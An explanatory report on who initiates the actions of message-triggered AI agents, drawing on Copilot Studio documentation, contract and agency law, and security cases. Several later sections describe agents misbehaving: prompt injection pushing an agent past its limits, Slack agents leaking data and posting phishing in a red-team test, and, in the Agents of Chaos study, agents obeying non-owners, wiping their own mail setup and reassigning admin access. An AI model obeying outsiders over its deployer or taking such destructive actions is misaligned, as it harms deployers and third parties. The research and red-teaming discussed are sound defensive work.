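# Who initiated a message-triggered AI agent's action: timing, content and authorization

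## Message-triggered agents and the three parts of the question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads input and chooses which software tools to run. A message-triggered agent starts work when a message such as an email or a support ticket arrives, without a request from its deployer at that moment. The deployer is the person or organization that set the agent up, gave it instructions and connected its tools. The sender is the person or system outside the deployment whose message starts a run, or whose text the agent reads during one.

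Message-triggered agents typically do routine tasks such as acknowledging help-desk tickets, filing job applications and paying small refunds. But the agent acts while nobody on the deployer's side is operating it, so it is not obvious who initiated the action. The sender may have had no idea that software would act on the message, and the deployer, who may have written the agent's instructions months earlier, has never seen the message.

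The question of who initiated a message-triggered agent's action has three parts: who chose when the action happened, who chose what it was about, and who authorized that kind of action in advance. This report uses the division as an analytical tool, and it is not an established doctrine or a vendor's terminology.

### One run, step by step

Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, is a convenient example because Microsoft documents each stage. At first, its agents only answered people who typed to them. In November 2024, Microsoft opened a public preview of triggers that let an agent react to events instead (*What’s new in Copilot Studio*, 2024). Microsoft calls these event triggers, to distinguish them from the topic triggers that a user sets off by typing. Some event triggers run on a schedule, but this report covers only those set off by an email, a ticket or some other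 message.

The agent's run begins when the message arrives. In Microsoft's *Mission 10*, a product training exercise, an employee adds a ticket with a title, a description of the problem and a priority to a list of IT support requests. The employee is addressing the help desk, and the ticket doesn't have to mention an agent.

Next, the trigger fires if the message meets the conditions that the agent's maker has set. (Microsoft calls the person who builds the agent its "maker" or "author"; in the terms used here, that person is the deployer or works for it.) These conditions can be narrow. In Microsoft's *Mission 04*, another exercise, a recruiting agent responds only to emails that have an attachment and the word "Application" in the subject line, and a further check accepts only PDF files. The delay between the message's arrival and the start of the run depends on whether the trigger collects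 messages singly or in batches.

The trigger then combines the message with instructions and passes the result, called the payload, to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the payload is plain text or structured data, and the agent receives it as a message, much like a line typed in a chat. The default wording for one common trigger is only an instruction to use the content of the item that set it off. Makers can add directions to the payload and write general instructions that apply whatever the trigger. Both are part of the standing instruction, the text the deployer wrote beforehand to say how the agent should handle every message. In the help-desk exercise, the payload contains the body of the ticket, followed by a direction to acknowledge the ticket with a particular tool and an order not to wait for user input.

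The agent reads the maker's instructions and the sender's message as one text. Microsoft states that agents act only on "their author's design and instructions". That fairly describes what the maker intends, but it is less certain to describe what happens, because a language model has no guaranteed way to keep the maker's words apart from the sender's. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although the text's author had no authority to give one. A ticket would be an injection if its wording led the agent to disregard the deployer's limits, but not merely because it asked for a refund.

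After receiving the payload, the model chooses a tool call, which means choosing a tool and what to put in each of its fields. Microsoft states that the model can select only from actions the maker has defined. The maker can also preset any field whose value never varies. The model fills in the other fields, guided by written descriptions. The help-desk tool sends an email, and the maker describes the recipient as whoever submitted the ticket and the text as an acknowledgement that promises to aim for a reply within three working days. The address therefore comes from the ticket, the gist of the email from the maker, and the wording from the model.

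This step is less predictable than the others. When an agent does not call the expected tool, Microsoft advises the maker to write fuller instructions, improve the descriptions or name the tool explicitly. If that fails, the maker can move the work into a conventional automated flow. Makers control the choice of tool by drafting and testing, which gives them less control than a programmer has over an ordinary function call.

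Finally the call runs, on credentials that somebody stored beforehand, and the email goes out or the record changes.

Microsoft has since moved triggers out of the agent in a rebuilt version of Copilot Studio. *Copilot Studio's New Harness*, a practitioner's account by powerplatstack from August 2026, reported that this version had left preview. The maker now builds a workflow that starts with a trigger and includes the agent as one step. The workflow fixes the order of events, and Microsoft says the agent handles whatever calls for judgement, such as interpreting a document or routing an exception. Agents built the older way keep working, according to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*. The change has limited bearing on the question of initiation, because a message still starts the run, the model still reads it alongside instructions written earlier, and the tool call still needs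 somebody's access rights. It does give the maker a clearer place to decide how much of the run to leave to the model.

### Whose credentials the action runs on

An agent needs an account to send email or move money. For event triggers in the older design, that account is the maker's, according to Microsoft's documentation as of mid-2026. The trigger itself can connect only through the maker's account, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, so makers can only watch for events in systems they can already access. For the agent to run unattended, every tool that requires a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials. The training material tells makers that the agent performs all its actions "as you".

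Before a maker publishes such an agent, Microsoft warns that people without authorization of their own might use the maker's access to reach data through the agent or prompt it to act. An outsider with no account can therefore trigger an action that runs under an employee's name.

In 2025 Microsoft announced an alternative, triggers that would run on end users' credentials. Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduced the notice, which gave June 2, 2025 as the general release date. The maker would build and share the agent, and each user would then supply credentials and switch it on, after which it would operate on that user's behalf. The date slipped to August 2025 in a Microsoft release plan. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* still listed the feature among the additions due in 2026, but as of June 2026 Microsoft's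 own list of features planned for April to September 2026 did not include it.

Microsoft then brought the option back under another name. In a notice that itelio reposted, Microsoft announced that makers would be able to share autonomous agents with end users and run the triggers on those users' credentials, with a public preview on July 30, 2026. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) lists the preview of this kind of sharing for August 2026 and general release for January 2027. On those dates, the end-user option is at most a preview in the autumn of 2026, so the 2025 announcement probably doesn't describe how deployed agents already work.

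Administrators were due to gain a setting on August 25, 2026 that blocks maker-provided credentials across an agent's tools and allows only end users' credentials. The setting is off by default, according to the notice that itelio reposted. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* also lists a preview in which each agent automatically receives its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, so that administrators can set permissions for that specific agent. The account behind an action may therefore belong to the maker, to a user who enabled the agent or, as that preview matures, to the agent itself.

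The account name shows whose access the agent used, but little else. Suppose an employee builds the help-desk agent in March and a colleague files a ticket at three in the morning in June. The agent acknowledges the ticket under the employee's account, though the employee neither chose that moment nor knew about the ticket. Switching to end-user credentials would change the account name but wouldn't solve this problem. In Microsoft's scheme, the end user is the person who switches the agent on for their own account. A stranger whose email later triggers the agent is not the end user, and supplies no credentials under either arrangement.

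Attribution means linking an action to a person. An account name is one piece of evidence for it, and electronic-commerce law has its own rules for attribution, which bear on the case for naming the deployer. Attribution does not by itself settle blame or liability. For example, tracing a payment back to a particular employee's setup leaves open whether that employee did anything wrong.

### Timing, content and advance authorization

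Timing control is the power to determine when an action happens. Content control is the power to determine an action's subject or details, or which action the agent takes. Advance authorization is permission for a class of actions, given before any particular message exists.

Advance authorization differs from case approval, which is permission for one particular action, given once its details are known. A manager gives advance authorization by telling staff in January that they may refund small orders, and case approval by looking at a single refund and signing it. Message-triggered agents can have both. According to powerplatstack, the newer Copilot Studio workflows allow a step at which a person must approve before the run continues. The help-desk exercise has no such step, so any permission the agent has for that email was given before the ticket existed. The payload also contains an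 instruction not to wait for anyone.

One person usually holds all three powers, so a single verb can cover them. Someone who buys a train ticket from her own account chooses when to buy it and which train to take, and she needs no one's permission to spend her own money. If asked who initiated the purchase, she can say "I did" without wondering which of the three powers the question was about. An agent in a chat window stays close to this pattern because the user decides when to type a request and what to ask for, although an employer may have decided in advance what the agent can do.

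A message-triggered agent separates the timing, content and authorization of an action, but everyday language does not clearly distinguish them. Microsoft's own pages place the start of the action in three different places. One passage refers to the event that "initiates the trigger", which places the start outside the deployment. The recruiting exercise describes triggers as signals that let the agent "initiate work", which places it in the software. The statement that the agent performs its actions "as you" places it with the maker. Each description is reasonable for some stage of the run, but together they do not identify a single initiator.

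Microsoft's procedure for testing a trigger isolates the timing part of the question. Until the maker publishes the agent, a new trigger does not start it automatically. The maker causes the event once, perhaps by filing a trial ticket, then selects the resulting payload from a list and presses a button to start the run. After publication, the next ticket starts a run automatically. The standing instruction, tools, credentials and wording of the ticket can be identical in both cases. But in the test the maker decides when the agent acts, while after publication it acts when someone else's message arrives, within whatever conditions the maker left in place. The maker therefore initiated both runs in the sense of authorizing them in advance, but only the test run in the sense of choosing its moment.

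### A refund at 02:14

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. An online shop runs an agent on its customer-service tickets. The standing instruction permits the agent to refund up to $200, to the original card, for orders delivered in the last 30 days. At 02:14 one night, while the staff are asleep, a customer's ticket arrives asking for $60 back on an order that qualifies, and the agent pays it.

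Before the ticket existed, the shop wrote the instruction, including the ceiling, the time limit and the rule about the card. It also connected a payment tool and stored the tool's credentials. It set the trigger to fire on new tickets at any hour and did not require staff to approve each refund. Nobody at the shop knew of this customer's request or did anything at 02:14.

The customer wrote and sent the ticket, which specified the order and the amount. Sending it also determined when the payment was made, apart from the system's response time. The customer did not set the $200 limit, had no access to the payment tool and may have expected a person to read the ticket in the morning.

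The agent read the ticket and the standing instruction, checked the request against the three conditions, selected the refund tool and filled in the amount. The credentials were valid, so the payment system accepted the call and returned $60 to the card used for the order.

The customer was entitled to ask for the refund, and the shop had said it would allow refunds of that kind. The case involves no injection, error or dispute about the facts. One could name the shop as the initiator, name the customer, or decline to name a single initiator.

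## The view that the deployer initiates the action

On this view, the shop initiated the $60 refund when it switched the agent on. It had already decided to pay a refund for any ticket that met its three conditions, so nobody at the shop had anything left to decide at 02:14. The customer's ticket met the conditions, and the payment followed from that decision.

Orders to a stockbroker work similarly. An investor tells her broker to sell her shares if the price falls to $40. Months later a stranger's trade pushes the price down to $40, and the broker sells. The investor sold those shares, even if she was asleep at the time. The stranger's trade met her condition, but few people would say that the stranger initiated her sale.

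The refund depended on the customer's ticket as much as on the shop's agent, so the case for the deployer has to rest on what each party chose, not on the fact that nothing would have happened without the shop. The shop chose to connect tickets to payments, and the customer only made a request within that arrangement. Without an agent, the same ticket would have waited in a queue until morning.

The absence of staff doesn't weaken this argument much. The shop let the agent run unattended because it wanted refunds to go out without anyone having to think about them.

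### If-then plans

The argument assumes that an action can belong to someone who did not choose its exact moment. Psychological research on planning gives this some support. In *Implementation Intentions*, Gollwitzer (1999) distinguished a goal intention, which names an end such as exercising more, from an implementation intention (or if-then plan), which names a situation and a response to it, such as "When I get home from work, I will go for a run." The person deliberates in advance and can start without deliberating again when the situation arises. Gollwitzer's metaphor for this was "passing the control of one's behavior on to the environment".

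Such plans seem to make people more likely to act. In one study, students named projects they meant to finish over the Christmas break. Two-thirds of those who had decided when and where to start a difficult project finished it, compared with a quarter of those who had not. Planning made no difference for easy projects. The students had made their plans unprompted, so the planners may simply have been keener. To address this, the experimenters in a follow-up asked all participants to write a report about Christmas Eve within 48 hours of it, and told half of them to pick a time and place to write it. Three-quarters of that half wrote the report on time, compared with a third of the others.

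Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) cited a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, which found that people with if-then plans did better by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.65).

Gollwitzer was studying how to get people to act and did not address who initiated the act, but the answer is clear in his examples. If a student plans to write the report straight after breakfast and then does so almost automatically, she initiated the writing, and breakfast was only her cue. By analogy, the shop initiated the refund, although a ticket triggered it.

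However, the analogy does not fully support the view that the deployer initiates the action. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe if-then plans as delegating control over the *initiation* of behavior to a chosen opportunity. On that description, the act is still the planner's, but the planner has given up control of when it starts. Likewise, the refund would be the shop's act, but the ticket would determine when it happens.

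Unlike the shop's staff, who are asleep, the student is present when her cue arrives and can change her mind. Her cue is also a time of day, not something a person does for a purpose. A closer comparison would be a woman who decides that the next time her brother phones for money, she will lend him whatever he asks for. Lending the money is certainly her action, but her brother chooses the day and the sum, and he phones in order to get the money.

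### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

Lawyers have dealt with machines that act for absent people for decades, and their rules mostly support the view that the deployer initiates the action. The most recent international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024), from the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model statutes for national legislatures to enact. The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without a person having to review them or intervene. The definition includes systems whose output is not fully predictable, so it covers agents built on language models. The Model Law has no force of its own, but the UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that states consider it when they write laws on electronic commerce.

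Article 7 of the Model Law deals with attribution. Its first rule is that if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. UNCITRAL (2025) explained in the accompanying guide that the agreement could be in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform that both parties have joined.

Without an agreed procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". The phrase is vague, and the guide fills it in. The aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. UNCITRAL lists five factors that may matter:

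- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usage and the established practices between the parties.

The list is open-ended, and UNCITRAL assigns no weights to the factors. It does say that the person need not know about the individual operations the system carries out, so the deployer can't avoid attribution by showing that its staff were asleep at the time.

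Under the third paragraph of Article 7, an unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution either. The fourth paragraph leaves the legal consequences to other law. UNCITRAL regards attribution as a step that ordinarily comes before deciding liability, so a court could attribute a mistaken refund to the shop and then apply the law of mistake to decide whether the customer may keep the money.

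UNCITRAL recognized that businesses increasingly use systems that third parties operate, and attribution under its fallback rule does not depend on who operates them. A shop that rents its agent from a software company can still be the user. UNCITRAL also left the law of agency in place, so an employee whose stored credentials the agent uses may be acting on the shop's behalf.

All this supports the deployer's side, but Article 7 is mainly about whether to attribute an output to a person or to the system, not about which person. UNCITRAL's guide describes attribution here as linking an output to a person *to the exclusion of the system itself*. By contrast, UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had rules for choosing between people, for example when an impostor sends a message in someone else's name. Article 7 therefore gives the deployer's side a much stronger argument against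 attributing the action to the software than against attributing it to the customer. Only the strongest-link test compares one person's claim with another's, and it appears in the guide, not in the article.

Businesses could write a similar rule into their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The European Law Institute, which is running the project with UNCITRAL, had not approved the draft as of May 2026. Under the draft's basic term, a party bears the legal effects of an automated action if it used the system to do something it would otherwise have done itself. That wording is useful when both sides share one system, as they might on an online marketplace. It would also distinguish fairly clearly between a shop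 and its business customers, since shops pay refunds and customers ask for them.

The draft protects a deployer whose system does something strange more than Article 7 does. It offers several optional clauses that release the deployer from unexpected outcomes, in some versions only if the deployer gives prompt notice. The protection depends largely on how the contract defines "unexpected". Suppose an agent with a $200 ceiling refunds $600 to a business customer. If the contract defines an unexpected outcome as a departure from the limits that the user set, the shop can simply point to the ceiling. If the definition refers to what the parties could reasonably expect, the shop and the customer may end up arguing about how often agents of this type exceed their limits.

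### Intention formed in advance

American law adopted a similar approach much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters explained in their comments that a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", meaning a computer program or other automated tool the person uses.

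The drafters' examples include systems that react to messages. In one, an automaker's computer receives information within programmed limits and sends an order to a supplier's computer. The supplier's computer checks that the order falls within its own limits, confirms it and arranges shipment. Nobody at the supplier reads the order, and the automaker's message determines when the confirmation goes out. The drafters nevertheless treated the supplier as acting through its own electronic agent.

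Section 14 addresses the objection that a contract needs a human intention behind it. In the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* page, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. This is almost exactly the deployer argument, since the relevant decision was made at set-up and the law doesn't require another one later.

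German legal opinion has reached the same conclusion without a statute. Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* that the prevailing view there treats AI as its user's tool. Its supporters argue that commissioning the system shows a general intention to act and to make contracts. They say this intention covers whatever the system then declares, provided the other party would take it as a binding declaration. Kern also describes a law in the United Arab Emirates that gives legal capacity to the technology itself, though the business owner is still accountable for what the technology does.

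UNCITRAL considered a proposal to infer a person's state of mind about an automated action from the system's design and the circumstances of its launch. It decided against such a rule because the legal requirements varied too much from case to case, and left the matter to judges.

The American drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within preset programming, and they expected courts to reconsider the definition if programs became able to learn and act autonomously. The supplier's computer in their example checks an order against fixed limits. The shop's agent also has fixed limits, but it must first interpret the customer's message, so there are more ways for it to produce an outcome that nobody intended at set-up.

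The drafters' vocabulary creates a further difficulty for this view. They described an electronic agent as capable of *initiating* dealings with other parties once a party has activated it, yet they attributed the agent's acts to the person who activated it. Their rule therefore treats the deployer as the actor without requiring the deployer to be the initiator.

### The comparison with a human clerk

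Agency law has dealt for longer with people who act on instructions given in advance. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree in that sense, and Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. Agency law therefore applies to the shop's software only by analogy.

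The analogy is still useful. Under the Restatement's definition, which Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* reproduces, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants her to act that way. The Restatement's section on scope, which Open Casebook also quotes, extends this authority to acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

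Suppose the shop employed a night clerk and gave her the same instruction in January. In June she reads the ticket at 02:14 and refunds $60. Legally, she has actual authority to do this, even though her employer gave the permission months earlier and has never heard of this customer.

However, the test depends on what the clerk reasonably believes when she acts, so later events can change the result. If the owner had told her at midnight that refunds were suspended, she would have lost her authority at once, but the software would keep paying refunds until somebody edited its instruction or switched it off. A deployer can thus "authorize" a payment it no longer wants, but only in the sense that its old instruction is still running.

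Actual authority also does little to establish who initiated the refund. It makes the clerk's payment the shop's, but if someone asked her why she had refunded $60 in the middle of the night, she might well answer that a customer had asked for it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot it had deployed on its website. Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot in November 2022 to ask about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. According to another page on the same website, the policy did not apply to completed travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but could not get it.

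Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

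The chatbot answered only because Moffatt had typed a question, but that did not make the wrong answer Moffatt's own. The decision therefore gives some support to the view that the deployer initiates the action. It is not strong evidence, because nobody argued that Moffatt had initiated the answer. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving misleading information without reasonable care to someone who relies on it and loses money. Rivers therefore had to decide who was liable for the information, not who had initiated it. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the case as an incremental step from earlier law, which had concentrated on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

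### The refund under Articles 7 and 8

Suppose the shop's country has enacted the Model Law, including its optional parts. For the Model Law to apply, the refund must concern the formation or performance of a contract. It does, because UNCITRAL counts the exercise of agreed remedies as performance. The Model Law also covers consumer sales unless consumer-protection law provides otherwise. If the shop's terms contain no procedure for attribution, attribution depends on who used the agent to pay the refund.

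Most of the factors point to the shop. It deployed the agent and set the operating parameters, and sellers pay refunds under contracts of sale. But the control factor also covers control over *the action*, and the customer chose the order, the amount and, in effect, the moment. Both also benefited, since the customer received $60 and the shop saved staff time and perhaps kept a customer. A court would probably still name the shop because it has the strongest link to the action, even though the customer is linked to it too.

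UNCITRAL's definition of an action gives the customer a more definite role. An action is usually something the system produces, but it can also be an input the system processes, and an input belongs to the person who supplied it. Under this definition, the night's events include a request, which is the customer's action, and a payment, which is the shop's. The American statute likewise treats a person's input as their own doing. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the result if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. A customer who entered the wrong order number might use that rule after promptly notifying the shop and returning the money unspent.

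Article 8, which legislatures can leave out, covers outcomes that the deployer did not expect. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The customer can rely on an ordinary refund because the shop set up its agent to make this sort of payment.

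Suppose the agent misreads the ticket and refunds $600 on a $60 order. The payment is still attributable to the shop under Article 7. But Article 8 would probably stop the customer from insisting on the larger sum, because the shop had set a $200 ceiling and anyone who had paid $60 would realize that $600 was an error.

The result is similar if the customer deliberately includes a prompt injection in the ticket that makes the agent exceed its ceiling. The customer clearly knows that the shop does not expect the payment. Whether the shop could reasonably have expected it is more debatable, because prompt injection is a well-known weakness of these systems. The law of fraud or mistake might help the shop if Article 8 did not.

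That last case is a problem for reading Article 7 as a theory of initiation. The shop deployed the agent and used it to pay refunds, so the payment is probably still the shop's action, as it was when the request was honest. Yet most people would say that the manipulative sender initiated it. Article 7 can give a sensible legal answer in both cases because it identifies whose system acted and leaves the sender's conduct to Article 8 and other law.

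### Actions outside a contract

These rules also cover only part of what message-triggered agents do. The Model Law applies to forming and performing contracts. UNCITRAL suggests that the law's concepts may offer guidance outside contracts, but it did not try to settle attribution there. The American statute concerns transactions between people in business, commercial or governmental affairs, and its drafters excluded unilateral acts. When a help-desk agent acknowledges a colleague's ticket, or an email agent deletes a stranger's message as spam, there is usually no contract for either text to govern.

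For those actions, the case that the deployer initiates the action has to rely on the earlier comparison with the investor and her broker. The comparison is weakest in its treatment of the outsider, because the customer wrote to the shop to ask for $60 back, while the stranger whose trade moved the share price wanted nothing from the investor and had probably never heard of her.

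## The view that the sender initiates the action

The customer has a better claim to have initiated the refund than the stranger has to have initiated the investor's sale, because the customer asked for the refund.

The claim rests on what changed that night. The shop's agent, instructions and credentials were the same at 02:13 as at 02:14, and had been for months. They don't explain why a payment went out at that minute, for that sum, on that order, but the ticket does. When a dropped match burns down a barn, a fire investigator names the match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both, because the oxygen was there on all the days when the barn didn't burn. A running agent is a background condition of much the same kind. (The deployer's side can answer that the shop put this oxygen there on purpose.)

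The shop had also agreed in advance to a very large number of possible refunds, but it was the customer who picked out a particular one. This fits everyday commercial language, since online shops often invite customers to "initiate a return".

The shop may also never learn of this refund if its agent pays dozens of small ones a night. It is odd to say that someone initiated an event they never hear about, but employers never hear about most of what their staff do for them either. The shop's ignorance is a reason to doubt that it initiated the refund, though the refund is still the shop's.

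### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and uses it at another party's direction. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

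The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* explains that the compiler had permission to write to any file in that directory for this purpose. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler did. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show that this check succeeds, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

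The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and the operating system couldn't tell which one a particular request relied on. Adding rules didn't solve the problem. Hardy recalled that each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

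The user decided when to run the compiler and which file to name, so it would be strange to say that Tymshare initiated the overwriting of the billing file, even though it supplied all the authority for it. Proponents of this view say that the sender of a message that triggers an agent likewise directs the use of the deployer's credentials.

The comparison fits some runs better than others. Tymshare never wanted users to write to its billing file, but the shop does want its agent to pay refunds to customers who ask and qualify. Hardy's story shows that a program can use one party's authority to carry out an action that another party initiates, but it doesn't show that the outsider initiates every action that a message sets off.

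Workplace agents now have the same weakness. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, describes a month-long red-team exercise, in which testers attacked two agents in everyday use on the chat service Slack to find weaknesses. One agent helped staff with IT and security, the other with software development. The agents carried out requests using service accounts that had too much access, instead of the permissions of the employee who asked. They also disclosed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data, and one posted a phishing message to a channel that all staff could read. Microsoft's warning to makers who publish agents that run on the makers' credentials concerns the same risk.

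### Innocent agency

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets someone else to carry out the physical part of a crime counts as the principal offender if that other person doesn't know what they are doing or is too young to be responsible. If a man gives a courier a bomb and says the parcel contains books, the law treats the man as the bomber and the courier as his instrument.

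A person who acts through someone else can be responsible for the result even when the plan isn't followed. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it unused on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although she hadn't chosen who would give the poison or when.

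By analogy, someone who sends a manipulative ticket can be the initiator without knowing which program will read it or when. Software isn't a person, so a court might not need the doctrine and could instead treat the agent as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar, which would also make the sender the initiator.

Those who hold this view can also use the doctrine to reply to the argument that the deployer initiates the action. A courier company agrees in advance to carry parcels for anyone who pays, but that doesn't make it the bomber when a customer's parcel contains a bomb. Similarly, a shop that permits refunds in advance doesn't initiate a fraudulent one, even if the Model Law would attribute the payment to the shop.

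But innocent agency applies only where there is a crime. The mother was a murderer because she meant to kill. If she had believed the laudanum was medicine, she would not have murdered anyone, even if the same people had handled the bottle. The customer who asks for a $60 refund on an order that qualifies has done nothing wrong, so the doctrine does not apply to that refund.

### *Agents of Chaos*

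In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how far outsiders can direct other people's agents. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and software tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, rewrite its own instructions, and use email and the chat service Discord.

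Every agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions, which is roughly the deployer's role. Shapira and colleagues called everyone else who dealt with an agent a non-owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

The study gives no rate at which the agents obeyed non-owners, because it was designed to establish that certain failures happen, not to estimate how often. In the most relevant case study, non-owners asked agents to run commands, list and transfer files, and hand over emails. Some of these people had no connection with the laboratory, and no owner had introduced them. The agents complied with "most" of the requests, including some with no apparent purpose, and generally refused only those that looked suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person,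 and then the text of nine of them.

Other cases did more damage:

- A non-owner wanted an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the non-owner's approval it wiped its own mail setup. The owner had to reinstall it, and the email was still on the provider's server.
- A non-owner set two agents replying to each other. They went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge.
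- An agent mistook a non-owner for its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files at that person's request, and reassigned administrative access.
- A non-owner kept the right to edit a document that an agent consulted for its rules. The agent later removed people from a Discord server because the document listed them as banned.

Shapira and colleagues wrote that a non-owner "initiated" the nine-day exchange. People who think the sender initiates the action would describe it the same way, but Shapira and colleagues were describing an attack, not proposing a theory of initiation.

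The agents also refused many requests. They would not forge the sender's address on an email, alter stored email records or pass on a malicious broadcast. In one case, a researcher separately asked two agents with the same owner and the same model to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The researcher controlled what to ask for and when, but evidently not whether an agent would comply. A replay test, which runs an agent again with one input removed or changed, could measure how much of an outcome depends on the message.

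Owners also kept a power over agents that non-owners lacked. Under pressure from a researcher, one agent spent more than an hour committing to leave its own Discord server. Its owner then told it that the server was its own, and it immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira and colleagues concluded that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They traced this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. They left open who was responsible for the wiped mail setup, listing five candidates: the non-owner who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework and the provider of the model. They suggested that the answer might differ between psychology, philosophy and law.

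The study is good evidence that an outsider's message can determine what an agent does. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens in ordinary deployments, because the agents had unusually broad powers and the participants were trying to make them fail. It is also weaker evidence about timing, because the agents' scheduled check-ins often failed and a person sometimes had to tell an agent to look at its email. In those runs, that person started the work, though the email determined its subject.

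### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, outsiders directed an agent that far more people depended on. That March, Meta (2026) had announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to help at any hour with tasks such as updating a password. In a December 2025 post, updated on March 19, Meta (2025) added that the assistant could act on a growing set of requests, first on Facebook and later on Instagram.

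404 Media broke the story on June 1 in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Hackers claimed to have taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support agent to link new email addresses to those accounts. Accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The report relied largely on the hackers' statements and videos, but Meta soon confirmed the central point.

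According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, people locked out of Instagram could ask an AI-assisted tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account, but because of a bug in what Meta called "a separate code path", it did not, and it sent links to strangers. Meta maintained that the tool itself "functioned as intended".

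Meta discovered the problem on May 31, according to its letter, and Krebs on Security (2026) dated the wider spread of instructions on Telegram to the same day. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give April 17 as the date of the breach. Misuse may have begun earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media for the claim that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. April 17 is the better-supported starting date because Meta itself reported it to a regulator.

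The end date is less clear. Meta said it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the misuse, and its spokesman Andy Stone said on June 1 that the problem was fixed. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users said they had lost their accounts the next day, and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Some of the users who reported losses may have only just noticed earlier thefts.

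Meta told Maine that the incident affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* points out that the real account holders may have made some of the resets, so the figure is probably an overcount.

The outsiders chose when to send each request, which account to target and where the reset link should go. Nobody at Meta had to do anything when a request came in, and according to the official dates, more than six weeks passed before Meta noticed. Meta had permitted the tool to send reset links on request. It had not meant the tool to send them to addresses not connected to the account, but its system did so anyway.

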